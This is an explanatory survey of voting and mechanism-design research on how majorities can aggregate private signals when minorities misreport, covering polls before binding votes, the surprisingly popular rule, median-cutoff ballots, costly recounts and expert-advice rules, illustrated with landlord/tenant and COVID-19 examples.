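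Candidates who use polls to choose their platforms have a similar problem. Bernhardt and colleagues describe a model by Adam Meirowitz in which voters who expect to dislike the resulting policy misstate their views to pull it towards them. A voter slightly to the right of centre may claim to be much further right. In one type of equilibrium, all respondents claim to be as extreme as possible, so candidates learn only which side each respondent is on.

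Morgan and Stocken also compare polls with referendums on two options. Citizens always convey some information when they vote in a referendum, but a poll can sometimes convey none. Asking citizens for advice may therefore produce less evidence than letting them decide.

### A poll followed by a binding vote

Voters can learn from a poll instead of from an official. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) studies a procedure in which everyone receives a signal and then votes twice. The first vote is not binding. Voters see how many people chose each option, and then a simple majority in the second vote decides.

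In the earlier COVID-19 example, where 80 percent of voters receive a "high risk" signal if the risk is high and 60 percent do if it is low, a single vote succeeded when voters with that signal supported the policy with probability five in seven. It is hard to imagine a real electorate randomizing this way. With a poll, voters who all want the policy only when the risk is high can follow their signals in the first round. If more than 70 percent choose the policy, they all vote for it in the second round, and otherwise they all vote against it.

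Han and colleagues prove that a single vote has no equally simple solution when all voters share the same interests and the same signal is more common in both states. In that case, there is no strong equilibrium, even an approximate one, in which everyone follows the same rule without randomising.

Their main proposal for the second round is sincere voting. Voters whose preference depends on the state use the poll to update their beliefs and then choose the option that looks better. Write F for the number of partisans who always accept, C for the number of voters whose preference depends on the state, and π for the initial probability of H. As before, p and q are the probabilities of signal h in H and L. If both mistakes are equally bad, these voters accept when the number of "accept" votes in the poll is at least

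F + { ln[(1 − π)/π] + C × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] } ÷ ln[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))].

In one example, five of 20 voters always accept the COVID-19 policy, six always reject it and nine want it only if the risk is high. The initial probability of high risk is 0.6, and the signals are the same as before. The formula gives 10.95, so the nine accept if the poll shows at least 11 votes for the policy. Since five of these come from partisans, at least six of the nine must have received a "high risk" signal. High risk is 51 percent likely after six such signals but only 28 percent likely after five.

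The nine voters then decide together and outvote whichever partisans disagree with them. They are right about 76 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if they relied on the initial odds alone. With 200 voters in the same proportions, they would be right about 98 percent of the time.

Voters don't have to calculate the threshold exactly. In a large electorate, any threshold clearly between the poll results expected in the two states works. One natural choice is the result voters expected before the poll, which is 11.48 votes for the policy in the 20-person example. Voters then choose the "surprisingly popular" option, the one that got more votes in the poll than they expected.

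They do have to know roughly how many partisans there are. In the same example, the poll should show about 61 votes for the policy for every 100 voters if the risk is high and 52 if it is low, and the sincere threshold is about 57. If 30 voters in every 100 always accepted instead of 25, the poll would show 57 votes even when the risk was low, and a large electorate would often make the wrong choice.

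### Why every strong equilibrium succeeds

Han and colleagues prove that every approximate strong equilibrium of the two-round procedure gives the informed majority decision with probability approaching one. If the voters' strategies often failed to produce that decision, the voters whose preference depends on the state could gain by changing their strategies together. They would follow their signals in the poll, look at the count and then all vote the same way.

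Partisans might try to spoil this by casting poll votes that offset the others' evidence. The other voters can then reverse their own poll votes, choosing "reject" after signal h and "accept" after l. Their votes now add to the difference between the states instead of reducing it, so the count still reveals the state.

The proof also has to cover plans in which partisans vote against their own wishes in the binding round. A better decision makes acceptance more likely in H and less likely in L. If the rise in H is larger than the fall in L, the partisans who always want to accept gain on balance, and if it is smaller, the partisans who always want to reject gain. Whichever group gains can form a majority with the nonpartisan voters.

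Partisans may not answer the poll honestly. If all of them followed their signals, the poll would contain more evidence and the decision could still be right. But those who want the policy whatever the risk would rather answer "accept" every time, to convince the others that the risk is high. In equilibrium this does no harm, because the other voters know how many such partisans there are and subtract their answers.

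The theorem does not cover plans that are stable only against changes by one person, such as everyone ignoring the poll and voting to accept. Han and colleagues' test also compares complete plans for both rounds, chosen before the poll. They leave open how to extend it to groups that reconsider after seeing the poll result.

They tried the procedure on simulated electorates of 40 language-model agents deciding whether to hire a candidate. Five agents always wanted to hire, three never did, and 32 wanted to hire only a qualified candidate. The models were DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, and GPT-4o, which does not. When signals were right 80 percent of the time for both qualified and unqualified candidates, the agents always made the right decision, with or without a poll. The next table shows the results over 50 votes with the biased signals from the COVID-19 example.

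| Agents and information | Right decision with one vote | Right decision with a poll first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, exact probabilities | 56% | 88% |
| DeepSeek R1, vague description | 52% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, exact probabilities | 50% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, vague description | 52% | 50% |

Someone who saw all 32 signals could be right only about 90 percent of the time, so the DeepSeek agents with exact probabilities used the poll almost perfectly. The GPT-4o agents gained nothing from it. A poll helps only if voters understand that 60 percent support can be evidence against a proposal if they expected a good one to get 80 percent.

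### What landlords could do to the poll

Han and colleagues' theorem covers only three types of voter: those who always accept, those who always reject, and those who want to accept in H and reject in L. Neither the always-accept group nor the always-reject group may exceed half the electorate. In a more general version, voters can differ in how much they care about each outcome, but nobody may like acceptance less in H than in L. Landlords and tenants cannot both meet this condition, so the theorem does not cover a minority with opposed preferences. The theorem also assumes that everyone's signals are equally good.

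We can calculate what such a minority could do by combining this procedure with Deng and colleagues' argument about a single vote. This calculation extends their work and is not a published theorem.

In the earlier example of a town with 70 tenants and 30 landlords, signal h appears with probability 0.75 in state H and 0.5 in state L. Residents answer a poll on whether they expect rents to rise. The tenants answer honestly, conclude that the state is H if more than 62.5 percent of all answers are "rise", and vote as a block. Their block always wins the binding vote, so the landlords can influence the result only through the poll.

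| Landlords' answers | "Rise" answers in H | "Rise" answers in L | Tenants decide wrongly in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75 | 50 | Neither |
| All say "rise" | 82.5 | 65 | L |
| All say "fall" | 52.5 | 35 | H |
| The opposite of the truth, if they know the state | 52.5 | 65 | Both |

These answers are misreports, unlike the landlords' block vote in the earlier sections, because they work only by giving tenants a false impression. In the last row, the tenants would do better to ignore the poll and vote as a block instead.

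The poll is safe if the tenants' own answers differ between the two states by more than the number of landlords. This means that αΔ must exceed 1 − α, or

α > 1/(1 + Δ).

In the example, tenants must make up more than 80 percent of the electorate when a poll precedes the vote, compared with just over 83 percent in a single vote. The required share falls because tenants can judge the poll result against any threshold instead of a fixed one half. If the signals were equally accurate in both states, the poll would not lower the required majority. When tenants make up more than 80 percent, even landlords who know the state cannot mislead them. With 90 tenants and ten landlords, on average at least 67.5 residents say "rise" in H and at most 55 do in L, whatever the landlords say.

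Below the limit, the cycle from the single vote returns. Tenants who expect every landlord to say "rise" can correct for it by raising their threshold to about 74. But landlords who know the new threshold can all say "fall" and win in H. A poll therefore gives a 70 percent majority no stable protection against a minority that coordinates its answers.

The poll's wording matters even if everyone answers honestly. If the poll asked how people intended to vote, and everyone named the option their own signal favoured, 40 residents would choose "accept" in H and 50 in L. The states would differ by only ten answers instead of 25, because the landlords' evidence would partly cancel the tenants'. Procedures that ask voters for something other than a choice can avoid this loss of information.

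### Polls that show how many people are on each side

Pre-election polls usually ask people what they want, not what they know about the state. Such polls can harm a majority if voting takes time or effort. *Public information and electoral bias* (2009) compares elections in which voters know how preferences are distributed with elections in which they do not. When everyone knows the distribution, the minority makes up for its smaller numbers by voting at a higher rate, and each option wins half the time. For example, 70 tenants and 30 landlords would each cast 21 votes if 30 percent of the tenants and 70 percent of the landlords voted.

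When voters do not know which side is larger, both groups vote at the same rate. The majority then wins more often than when voters do know, and fewer people vote in total. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that this depends on each option being equally likely beforehand to have majority support. A poll can do less harm to the majority in a town where everybody already knows that most residents are tenants.

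People also have reason to lie about their preferences. Burke and Taylor (2008), in *What's in a poll?*, find that honest answers are an equilibrium if the electorate is small and voting costs are close to zero. If the electorate is large or voting costs are significant, respondents misreport to influence who votes. For example, a landlord might claim to be a tenant so that tenants expect to win without voting and stay at home.

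Polls can have a better effect when voters must decide how much attention to give an election. In *Elections with Opinion Polls* (Gomberg and Hoshino, 2025), voters can put effort into learning about both the options and the likely margin. Elections with polls can then reach the correct choice more often than elections without them, even if some voters are partisans.

### How honest are people in the laboratory?

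People are often more honest than these theories predict. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, ran experiments with and without discussion before the vote. Some groups had common interests and others had conflicting ones. The groups decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity.

Without discussion, the voting rules produced significantly different decisions, in the directions theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and improved decisions in every setting. People generally sent their messages to the whole group and consistently revealed their private information, and their messages predicted the group's decision well.

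The weaker effect of the voting rule fits theory better than the members' honesty does. If discussion brings a group to agreement, everyone can vote the same way, and the option passes whether it needs five or seven of the nine votes. But groups with conflicting interests should have had trouble agreeing because, by Coughlan's reasoning, some members gain by hiding evidence.

The obvious explanation, a dislike of lying, may not be enough. *Why Do Committees Work?* reports an experiment in which people received private signals, could send one of two messages, and then voted by majority or unanimity. The messages were truthful, and recipients correctly expected them to be. The groups decided significantly better than the theory predicts, even after allowing for an aversion to lying.

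People were less reliably honest in an experiment that more closely resembles the housing dispute. In *Deliberative structures and their impact on voting under economic conflict*, one group had some information about the state of the economy and the other had none. Their interests conflicted in one state and coincided in the other, so only the informed group had any evidence of whether there was a conflict. In all three versions that allowed discussion, the informed group became less truthful over time, and the uninformed group became less trusting and less cooperative. When everyone could talk publicly, disrespectful messages from the informed group and uncooperative ones from the uninformed group made this worse.

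Groups can protect themselves by paying attention to who is speaking. Myers (2012), in *Interests, Information and Minority Influence in Deliberation*, found in laboratory and field experiments that groups discount information from members whose interests are in the minority. Tenants who do this are harder for landlords to mislead, but they also discount what landlords say truthfully, including warnings about something that would hurt both groups.

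## Can another procedure protect a majority that ordinary voting cannot?

In the main example, signal h appears with probability 0.75 in state H and 0.5 in state L, and tenants need more than five-sixths of the votes to be safe from organised landlords. Deng and colleagues designed a ballot that lowers this requirement to four-fifths, even if the landlords know exactly what the tax will do. They also proved that, at least for some kinds of signal, no similar procedure can protect a smaller majority.

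Residents who use this ballot report what they want and what they have heard, rather than voting on the tax. A fixed rule then turns their reports into a decision. The idea came from research on questions that most people answer wrongly.

### Choosing the answer that beats expectations

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but most people think Philadelphia is, because it is large and famous. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to find the right answer in such cases. Each person answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital, and predicts how many others will say yes. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

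People who say yes to the Philadelphia question expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know about Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high. The actual "yes" vote is lower than predicted, so "no" wins.

For example, suppose that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent would if it were not. Everyone knows both figures but not which case is true, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60 and 90 percent. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual yes vote is close to 60 percent, below the predictions.

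Asking people how confident they are is not enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with an example in which ideally rational people answer two questions. The second is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
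| "Yes" share predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" share predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, so no rule that uses only these could get both questions right. The predictions reveal the difference.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged as benign or malignant, and the prices of modern artworks. The rule made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48 percent fewer errors on state capitals but only 14 percent fewer on general knowledge, where people usually predicted a fairly even split and the rule had little chance to change the result. On the 290 items for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

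The art results show how the surprisingly popular rule corrects for an assumption that voters share. A typical art professional had a 30 percent chance of recognising that a work worth $100,000 would sell for more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals recognised it only 10 percent of the time. Each of them reasonably assumed that most works are cheap, and a majority vote counts that assumption once for every voter. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a work counted as expensive if about a quarter of the professionals thought it was.

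These people had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, but residents voting on a tax might, and they could easily exploit the rule. Suppose everyone in the main example reports their signal, the two states are equally likely, and the state is L. About 50 of every 100 residents report h. When all residents predict that number honestly, their predictions average about 62, so the rule correctly selects L. If 20 of every 100 instead predict that nobody will report h, the average falls to about 49 and the rule selects H, although nobody has lied about their signal.

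Prelec and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest rewarding people for honest answers. But Han and colleagues (2023) point out that methods that pay people for information assume those people do not care about the result, and that ordinary votes involve no payments.

### Making honest answers stable without payments

Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, adapted the rule for voters who do care about the result. Their example is a university department deciding whether to hire someone, but the questionnaire works equally well for the earlier COVID-19 policy. Each voter picks one of four statements:

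- I want the policy whatever the risk.
- I oppose the policy whatever the risk.
- What I have learned makes me more inclined to accept it than before.
- What I have learned makes me more inclined to reject it than before.

Voters who choose one of the last two also predict what percentage of all voters will choose the first or third. The words "than before" matter because someone who thought high risk was 10 percent likely and now thinks it is 30 percent likely may still oppose the policy, even though her signal points to high risk.

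If more than half of the voters are partisans of the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the rule scores the ballots as follows.

| Voter | Signal on the ballot | Prediction on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Always wants the policy | High risk | 0% |
| Never wants the policy | Low risk | 100% |
| Wants it only if the risk is high | As reported | As reported |

The policy passes if the share of "high risk" signals exceeds the median prediction.

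Suppose, as before, that 25 percent of voters always accept the policy, 30 percent always reject it, and the remaining 45 percent want it only if the risk is high, which has an initial probability of 0.6. About 61 percent of all ballots, including those of partisans, show "high risk" if the risk is high, and 52 percent do if it is low. The nonpartisan voters predict that this share will be 56 or 58 percent, depending on their own signals. Neither partisan camp makes up half the electorate, so the median prediction is one of these two figures. Both lie between 52 and 61, so the policy passes only when it should. A single ballot therefore achieves the same result as the two-round procedure, which used a poll and a second vote.

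Partisans who favor the policy want as many "high risk" signals and as low a median as possible. The scoring already gives them the most helpful signal and prediction they could have reported, so they cannot gain by pretending to be undecided. The nonpartisans nearly always get the decision they want, and the probability of a wrong decision shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that the two partisan camps cannot both gain from a joint plan, and that honest reporting is an approximate strong equilibrium.

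The median is much harder to manipulate than the average. In the earlier case, where 20 of 100 residents predicted that nobody would report h, the median prediction would stay at about 58, and the rule would still select L.

As in the two-round procedure, voters must know how many partisans there are on each side. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that if voters have only partial knowledge of these numbers, no procedure can both make honest reporting stable in this way and reliably produce the informed majority decision.

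The procedure is also unsuitable for landlords and tenants. A partisan's most helpful report is the same in both states, so the procedure can fill it in for her. But a landlord wants the evidence to point to L when the state is H and to H when the state is L, so no fixed entry on her ballot would satisfy her.

### A ballot for landlords and tenants

Deng and colleagues keep the median but replace the predictions with a different cutoff. Their procedure has five steps.

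1. Each resident reports whether they are a landlord or a tenant, which signal they received, and a cutoff that they calculate from how often the signals appear in each state.
2. The group with more reported members becomes the majority type.
3. The median of the reported cutoffs becomes the cutoff for the whole electorate.
4. If the share of residents reporting l is above this cutoff, the procedure takes the state to be L. Otherwise it takes the state to be H.
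5. The option that the majority type wants in that state wins.

An honest resident reports the cutoff

probability of l in L ÷ (probability of l in L + probability of h in H).

In the main example, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75), or 40 percent. If everyone reports honestly, about 50 percent of residents report l in state L and 25 percent do in state H, so a large electorate identifies the state correctly.

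Suppose the landlord minority tries to change the result. They cannot make themselves the majority type, because more than half of the residents report that they are tenants. They cannot move the median either, because more than half report the correct cutoff. They can only influence how many residents appear to have received each signal.

Write a for the probability of l in L and b for the probability of h in H. If tenants make up a share α of the electorate and report honestly, the worst cases are

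- αa of all residents reporting l in L, if every landlord reports h;
- 1 − αb of all residents reporting l in H, if every landlord reports l.

The procedure identifies both states correctly if the cutoff lies between these two figures. There is room for such a cutoff only if αa is greater than 1 − αb, which means that α(a + b) must exceed one. Since the signal gap Δ is a + b − 1, the condition is

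α > 1/(1 + Δ).

The cutoff a/(a + b) lies between the two figures whenever this condition holds. As the majority shrinks towards the threshold, the two figures converge to this cutoff, so no other cutoff would work for every majority above the threshold.

With Δ = 0.25, the threshold is 1/1.25, or 80 percent.

| Tenants' share | Fewest reports of l in L | Most reports of l in H | Does a 40% cutoff separate them? |
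|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 32.5% | Yes |
| 84% | 42% | 37% | Yes |
| 82% | 41% | 38.5% | Yes |
| 80% | 40% | 40% | No |
| 70% | 35% | 47.5% | No |

This ballot protects an 82 percent majority, but an ordinary vote does not. The electorate need not be enormous. If tenants make up 90 percent of 1,000 residents and every landlord tries to make the procedure identify the wrong state, it identifies the true state more than 99.9 percent of the time, whichever state that is.

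### Why the cutoff matters

The surprisingly popular rule would use a less suitable cutoff. If the two states are equally likely, tenants with signal h predict that 35 percent of residents will receive l, and those with signal l predict about 42 percent. In H, most tenants have signal h, so the median prediction is 35 percent. If tenants make up 84 percent of the electorate, landlords can raise the reported share of l to 37 percent by all claiming to have l. This exceeds the prediction, so the procedure would mistake H for L. By this calculation, tenants would need to make up about 87 percent of the electorate to be safe, which is more than they need in an ordinary vote.

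Predictions also depend on what people believed beforehand. If residents initially thought H was 90 percent likely, the median prediction in H would be only about 27 percent, and the tenants would need a majority of about 98 percent. Deng and colleagues' cutoff would stay at 40 percent, because it depends only on how often each signal appears in each state.

When signals are biased, tenants in an ordinary vote have to leave part of their evidence unused. In the main example, this reduces the difference between their support for the tax in the two states from 25 to 20 percentage points. The new ballot keeps the full 25-point difference because its cutoff adjusts to the signals. Its advantage depends on how biased the signals are.

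| Probability of h in H | Probability of h in L | Majority needed in an ordinary vote | Majority needed with the new ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 72% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 83% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 87.5% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 95% | 91% |

If signals are equally accurate in both states, as in the first row, the two procedures need the same majority. The improvement in the other rows is modest but worthwhile, and the ballot does not help the narrow majorities that most need protection.

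When the tenants' majority is above the threshold, the new ballot also lets them answer the questions honestly, without having to choose a voting plan or persuade some of their members to vote against their own signals. Deng and colleagues note that every strong equilibrium of the procedure then gives the tenants the right decision, including any in which people are not honest.

### Protection against a minority that knows the state

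The threshold is easier to interpret in the form

αΔ > 1 − α.

The majority's share times its signal gap must exceed the minority's share. The same condition made a poll safe when tenants used its result to vote as a block. In the main example, the honest reports of 84 tenants differ by 21 between the two states, and 16 landlords cannot cancel a difference that large.

When everyone voted on their own evidence, the comparison was between the majority's share times its signal gap and the minority's share times the minority's gap. Here the condition treats the minority's gap as one, so it drops out of the comparison and every landlord counts as a perfectly informed opponent.

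The guarantee therefore holds even if the landlords know the state. The worst they can do to the tenants is all report h when rents will fall or all report l when rents will rise, and the derivation already allows for both. Deng and colleagues assume that everybody's signals are equally good, so this extends their theorem, but the step in their proof that limits the landlords' influence does not use the quality of the landlords' signals. The tenants must base their cutoff on how often tenants receive each signal.

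Below the threshold, landlords can mislead this procedure as they could the poll, and they can win in both states if they know the state. If there are 70 tenants and 30 landlords, the tenants could respond by all reporting h. At most 30 percent of reports would be l, so the procedure would always choose H and reject the tax. The tenants would then get the right decision in only one of the two states, as they would by voting as a block.

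### Two situations that look the same

To protect the tenants, a procedure could ignore the signals of anyone who admits to being a landlord, but landlords could then say they are tenants. Deng and colleagues use this possibility to show that some majorities are too small for any similar procedure to protect.

Suppose there are 60 tenants and 40 landlords, and signals are right 75 percent of the time in either state. The signal gap is 0.5, so the threshold is two-thirds. The tenants report honestly, and all the landlords claim to be tenants. The landlords consider two plans. In plan A, 5 of them report h and 35 report l. Plan B reverses these numbers.

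| Average number of residents | State H, landlords use plan A | State L, landlords use plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Report being tenants | 100 | 100 |
| Tenants reporting h | 45 | 15 |
| Landlords reporting h | 5 | 35 |
| All reports of h | 50 | 50 |
| Decision the tenants want | Reject | Accept |

In both situations, the procedure receives ballots from 100 apparent tenants, about 50 of whom report h. It therefore has to treat the two situations alike, although the right decisions are opposite. If it usually accepts the tax given these ballots, the landlords can gain in H by using plan A. If it usually rejects the tax, they can gain in L by using plan B. They do not need to know the state to use either plan, because they would lose in both states by being honest, so trying it cannot leave them worse off.

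With 70 tenants and the same signals, the tenants' honest reports would differ by 35 between the states, which is more than 30 landlords could offset.

Counts vary by chance, so the proof also has to show that this variation does not reveal the landlords' misreporting. In both plans, each landlord chooses at random which signal to report, with the probabilities given above. Deng and colleagues prove that the counts in the two situations then become statistically indistinguishable as the electorate grows. Honest reporting therefore cannot be an approximate strong equilibrium that always gives the tenants the right decision.

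A second theorem covers procedures in which people are not expected to be honest. Suppose a procedure had a dishonest but stable pattern of reports that always led to the right decision. Its designer could build a new procedure that asks for each resident's type and signal, then submits the dishonest report for them. Honesty would be stable in the new procedure and would always lead to the right decision, which the first theorem rules out.

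### What could get around the limit?

Both theorems assume that the procedure is *anonymous*, meaning the outcome depends on which reports people submit and not on who submits them. A town with a reliable property register could drop this assumption by identifying the landlords and inferring the state from the tenants' reports alone. This would protect even a bare majority if the tenants were honest and numerous enough. But many differences of interest do not appear in any register, and landlords might object to a procedure that ignores their evidence.

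The theorems also assume that reports are *ordinal*, meaning that an honest report depends on a resident's type and signal but not on how much that resident stands to gain or lose. So the theorems don't cover procedures that measure the strength of people's preferences.

The second theorem considers only symmetric play, in which all tenants follow one plan and all landlords follow another. It does not rule out a good equilibrium in which members of the same group follow different plans. Both theorems also use strong equilibrium, which allows the whole minority to plan together. A minority that could organise only in small groups might be unable to carry out plans A and B.

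The assumption about signals is more of a problem. Deng and colleagues prove both theorems for signals that are equally accurate in H and L, and in that case their ballot has no advantage over majority voting. The theorems therefore do not strictly show that 80 percent is the best possible threshold in the main example.

The same argument seems to work there. With 70 tenants and 30 landlords, an average of 52.5 tenants report h in H and 35 do in L. If each landlord poses as a tenant and reports h with probability one-third in H and eleven-twelfths in L, the total number of h reports averages 62.5 in both situations, with the same chance variation around that average. Closer to the 80 percent threshold, landlords cannot always match the variation exactly, but the counts would still overlap too much for a procedure to tell the two situations apart reliably.

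### Making voters want to avoid a recount

Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, keep ordinary ballots but have a close result trigger a recount that is costly for everyone. Voters with opposed interests all want to avoid the recount, which gives them a common reason to vote on their evidence.

Suppose signals are right 75 percent of the time. The tax fails outright if more than 65 percent vote to reject it, and passes outright if fewer than 35 percent do. Otherwise there is a recount, which costs each resident a little, and the side with more votes wins.

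Consider a landlord with signal h who expects everyone else, including other landlords, to vote to reject after h and accept after l. She would like the tax to pass in H, but she expects about 75 percent to vote against it. Her vote could break a tie, but it is much more likely to decide whether the "reject" vote clears 65 percent and avoids a recount. With 100 other voters in H, exactly 65 "reject" votes are about 156,000 times as likely as a tie. She therefore does better to vote for rejection, even if a recount would cost her only a thousandth of what she has at stake in rents.

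A landlord with signal l accepts the tax for the same reason. The landlords' votes now add to the tenants' evidence instead of cancelling it, and a bare majority can get the right decision in both states. Recounts almost never happen in a large electorate. Damiano and colleagues' result requires precise recount thresholds, and neither state can be too likely beforehand. In this example, the initial probability of H would have to be between 25 and 75 percent. They also show that less precise thresholds can work if only some voters follow one of the two signals.

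This may not protect the tenants. The equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one voter at a time, so landlords acting together could still overturn it. If 40 of 100 residents were landlords and all voted to accept, only about 45 votes would be against the tax in H, and the landlords would win the recount. In this symmetrical example, the reverse pattern is also an equilibrium. If everyone expected others to accept after h and reject after l, even tenants would do the same to avoid a recount, and the landlords would win in both states.

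The incentive is also tiny, because with 1,000 voters the chance that one vote decides whether there is a recount is about one in two trillion. A landlord who even slightly prefers to vote as she believes would still do so.

### Paying for accurate predictions

False reports are also less attractive if they cost money. In *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, Monroe and Waggoner (2024) combine paid forecasts with a vote in which people can show how strongly they feel. Their procedure is for groups whose decisions affect outsiders, such as the shareholders of a non-profit company choosing a project that will cause pollution.

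Members first forecast each project's effect on outsiders by betting or by trading in a prediction market, where prices reflect the traders' combined beliefs. They then buy votes for the projects. The price rises with the square of the number bought, so two votes cost four times as much as one. The procedure adds the forecasts to the vote by simulating extra voters who represent the outsiders. Every project has some chance of being selected, and more votes increase that chance.

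This randomness solves a problem with paying for forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast about a project that does not go ahead, so forecasters might vote for whichever project would earn them the most. To prevent this, the procedure divides the reward by the project's probability of selection. If a project with a 5 percent chance is selected, a forecast about it earns 20 times what it would if selection were certain, so the expected reward does not depend on the vote.

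A member with a strong interest in the decision might still accept a loss on a false forecast, so the bets or trades must be large enough that a misleading forecast would cost the member more than they could gain from it. Monroe and Waggoner prove that with two options, the group loses at most a share of the possible benefit proportional to T to the power −2/5. T is the total benefit of the best option, including its effect on outsiders, divided by the largest value that any member places on an option. If T becomes 32 times as large, the limit on this share falls to a quarter.

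This guarantee concerns total benefit, so a minority with much more at stake can rightly prevail. It also does not cover the housing tax. Monroe and Waggoner assume that members know how much they value each option and are uncertain only about its effect on outsiders, but landlords and tenants are uncertain about their own gains and losses. The procedure could still be used in such cases, but how people would behave is an open problem. Someone would also have to measure the tax's effect on rents afterwards, separately from other influences on rents.

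### How much voters would have to know

Deng and colleagues' cutoff looks difficult for an ordinary resident to calculate. They suggest that residents could instead answer simpler questions, and the procedure would calculate the cutoff from their answers. Besides their type and signal, residents would report what percentage of people they expect to report l and how likely they think L is. They would then answer those last two questions again as if they had received the opposite signal.

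In the main example, with the two states equally likely, a resident with signal h would answer as follows.

| | With her own signal, h | If she had received l |
|---|---|---|
| Share of residents she expects to report l | 35% | 41.7% |
| Probability she gives to L | 40% | 66.7% |

Her expectation rises by 6.7 points when her belief in L rises by 26.7 points, a ratio of 0.25, which is the signal gap. From this gap and either column, the procedure can calculate that l appears 25 percent of the time in H and 50 percent of the time in L, which gives the 40 percent cutoff.

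The second column requires residents to imagine a signal, and Aina and colleagues found that people tend to treat imagined signals as less informative than real ones. This mistake may do little harm. If the resident thought signal l would make L only 55 percent likely, but adjusted her prediction of others' reports to match, the calculation would still give a cutoff of 40 percent.

The procedures make different demands on voters, and each protects the majority only under certain conditions.

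| Procedure | What voters need to know | Condition for protecting the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote with the most robust plan | How often each signal appears, and who should vote against theirs | Majority above 1/(2M) |
| Surprisingly popular rule | How others are likely to answer | Everyone is honest |
| Schoenebeck and Tao's questionnaire | How others are likely to answer, and the size of each partisan camp | No opposed preferences |
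| Deng and colleagues' ballot | How often each signal appears in each state | Majority above 1/(1 + Δ) |
| Costly recount | How others will vote, and which close results are most likely | Voters act individually |
| Monroe and Waggoner's forecasts and votes | One another's values | Uncertainty only about effects on outsiders, which someone can measure later |

Tenants can fill in Deng and colleagues' ballot without knowing the size of their majority, because the cutoff does not depend on it. They need to know the size only to judge whether the ballot is safe. The person running the procedure needs to know nothing about the signals, because the residents supply the cutoff.

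The median protects the cutoff from mistakes that only some residents make, but not from one that most of them share. Suppose 84 percent of residents are tenants and most people believe that l appears 60 percent of the time in L, when the true figure is 50 percent. The median cutoff would be about 44 percent. This cutoff would do no harm if everyone reported their signals honestly. But if all the landlords reported h, they could reduce the share of l reports in L to 42 percent, which is below the cutoff, and the result would be H.

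## How should a decision maker treat advice when some advisers mislead?

Suppose the town lets an official who wants what the tenants want decide on the housing tax. She doesn't know how the tax will affect rents, so she asks landlords, who follow the market. If she acted on their answers, each landlord would do best to report the opposite of what he believes. She can do better by committing in advance to a rule for turning advice into a decision, even if the rule sometimes makes her act against her own judgement.

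### Paying for honesty with an occasional concession

*Aggregation of expert opinions* (Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite, 2009) shows how a decision maker can get honest reports without paying for them. Its example is a commander who asks field officers how strong the enemy is, although the officers may want to avoid a battle. The paper's rule, adapted to the tax, has three steps.

1. Each adviser reports a signal and says which option he would want in each state.
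2. Usually, the official accepts the state that most advisers report and chooses what suits the tenants in that state.
3. With a small probability, she instead picks one adviser at random for scrutiny. If his signal matches the majority's, she chooses what he would want in the state the majority reports. If it does not match, she tosses a coin.

Suppose there are 11 advisers, all landlords, each with a signal that is right 90 percent of the time. The two states are equally likely, and a landlord has as much at stake in one as in the other. One landlord considers reporting the opposite of his signal while the other ten are honest. Without scrutiny, his lie changes the decision only if the others split five to five, which happens about once in 670 decisions. If the official scrutinises him, he gets the option he wants about 95 percent of the time by being honest and 55 percent of the time by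 lying.

By this calculation, scrutinising someone in just over 3 percent of decisions is enough to make the lie unprofitable. The official then makes the right decision for the tenants about 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if she ignored the landlords.

As the panel grows, each landlord becomes less likely to face scrutiny, but the chance that his report decides the outcome falls much faster. The next table shows how much scrutiny the official needs if the landlords are right only 60 percent of the time.

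| Advisers | Chance that one report is decisive | Decisions that need scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 in 97 | 51% |
| 301 | 1 in 9,900 | 5.6% |
| 501 | 1 in 760,000 | 0.13% |
| 1,001 | 1 in 29 billion | Less than 0.00001% |

Gerardi and colleagues prove that the necessary distortion approaches zero as signals become very accurate or as the number of advisers grows. This holds for almost any way the official might want to use the evidence.

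But rewarding agreement with the majority can encourage lying when signals are weak. Suppose H has an initial probability of only 0.3. A landlord with signal h still thinks L is more likely, so he expects most of the others to report l and would report l himself to pass the test. For large panels, the general version of the rule therefore bases the reward on both the adviser's report and the state that the whole panel's reports point to. In this example, the scrutinised landlord gets his choice with the following probabilities, and otherwise the official tosses a coin.

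| His report | The panel points to H | The panel points to L |
|---|---|---|
| h | 54% | 84% |
| l | 27% | 96% |

A landlord with signal h thinks H is 39 percent likely. He therefore expects to get his choice 72 percent of the time if he reports h and 69 percent if he reports l, so he does better by reporting honestly.

The official does not have to know which advisers are landlords. Advisers have reason to tell her their preferences, because she uses this information only to reward them. She does need a rough idea of how accurate the least accurate adviser is. If she is unsure, she can scrutinise more often, but she will then have to make more concessions.

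### What the rule assumes about groups of liars

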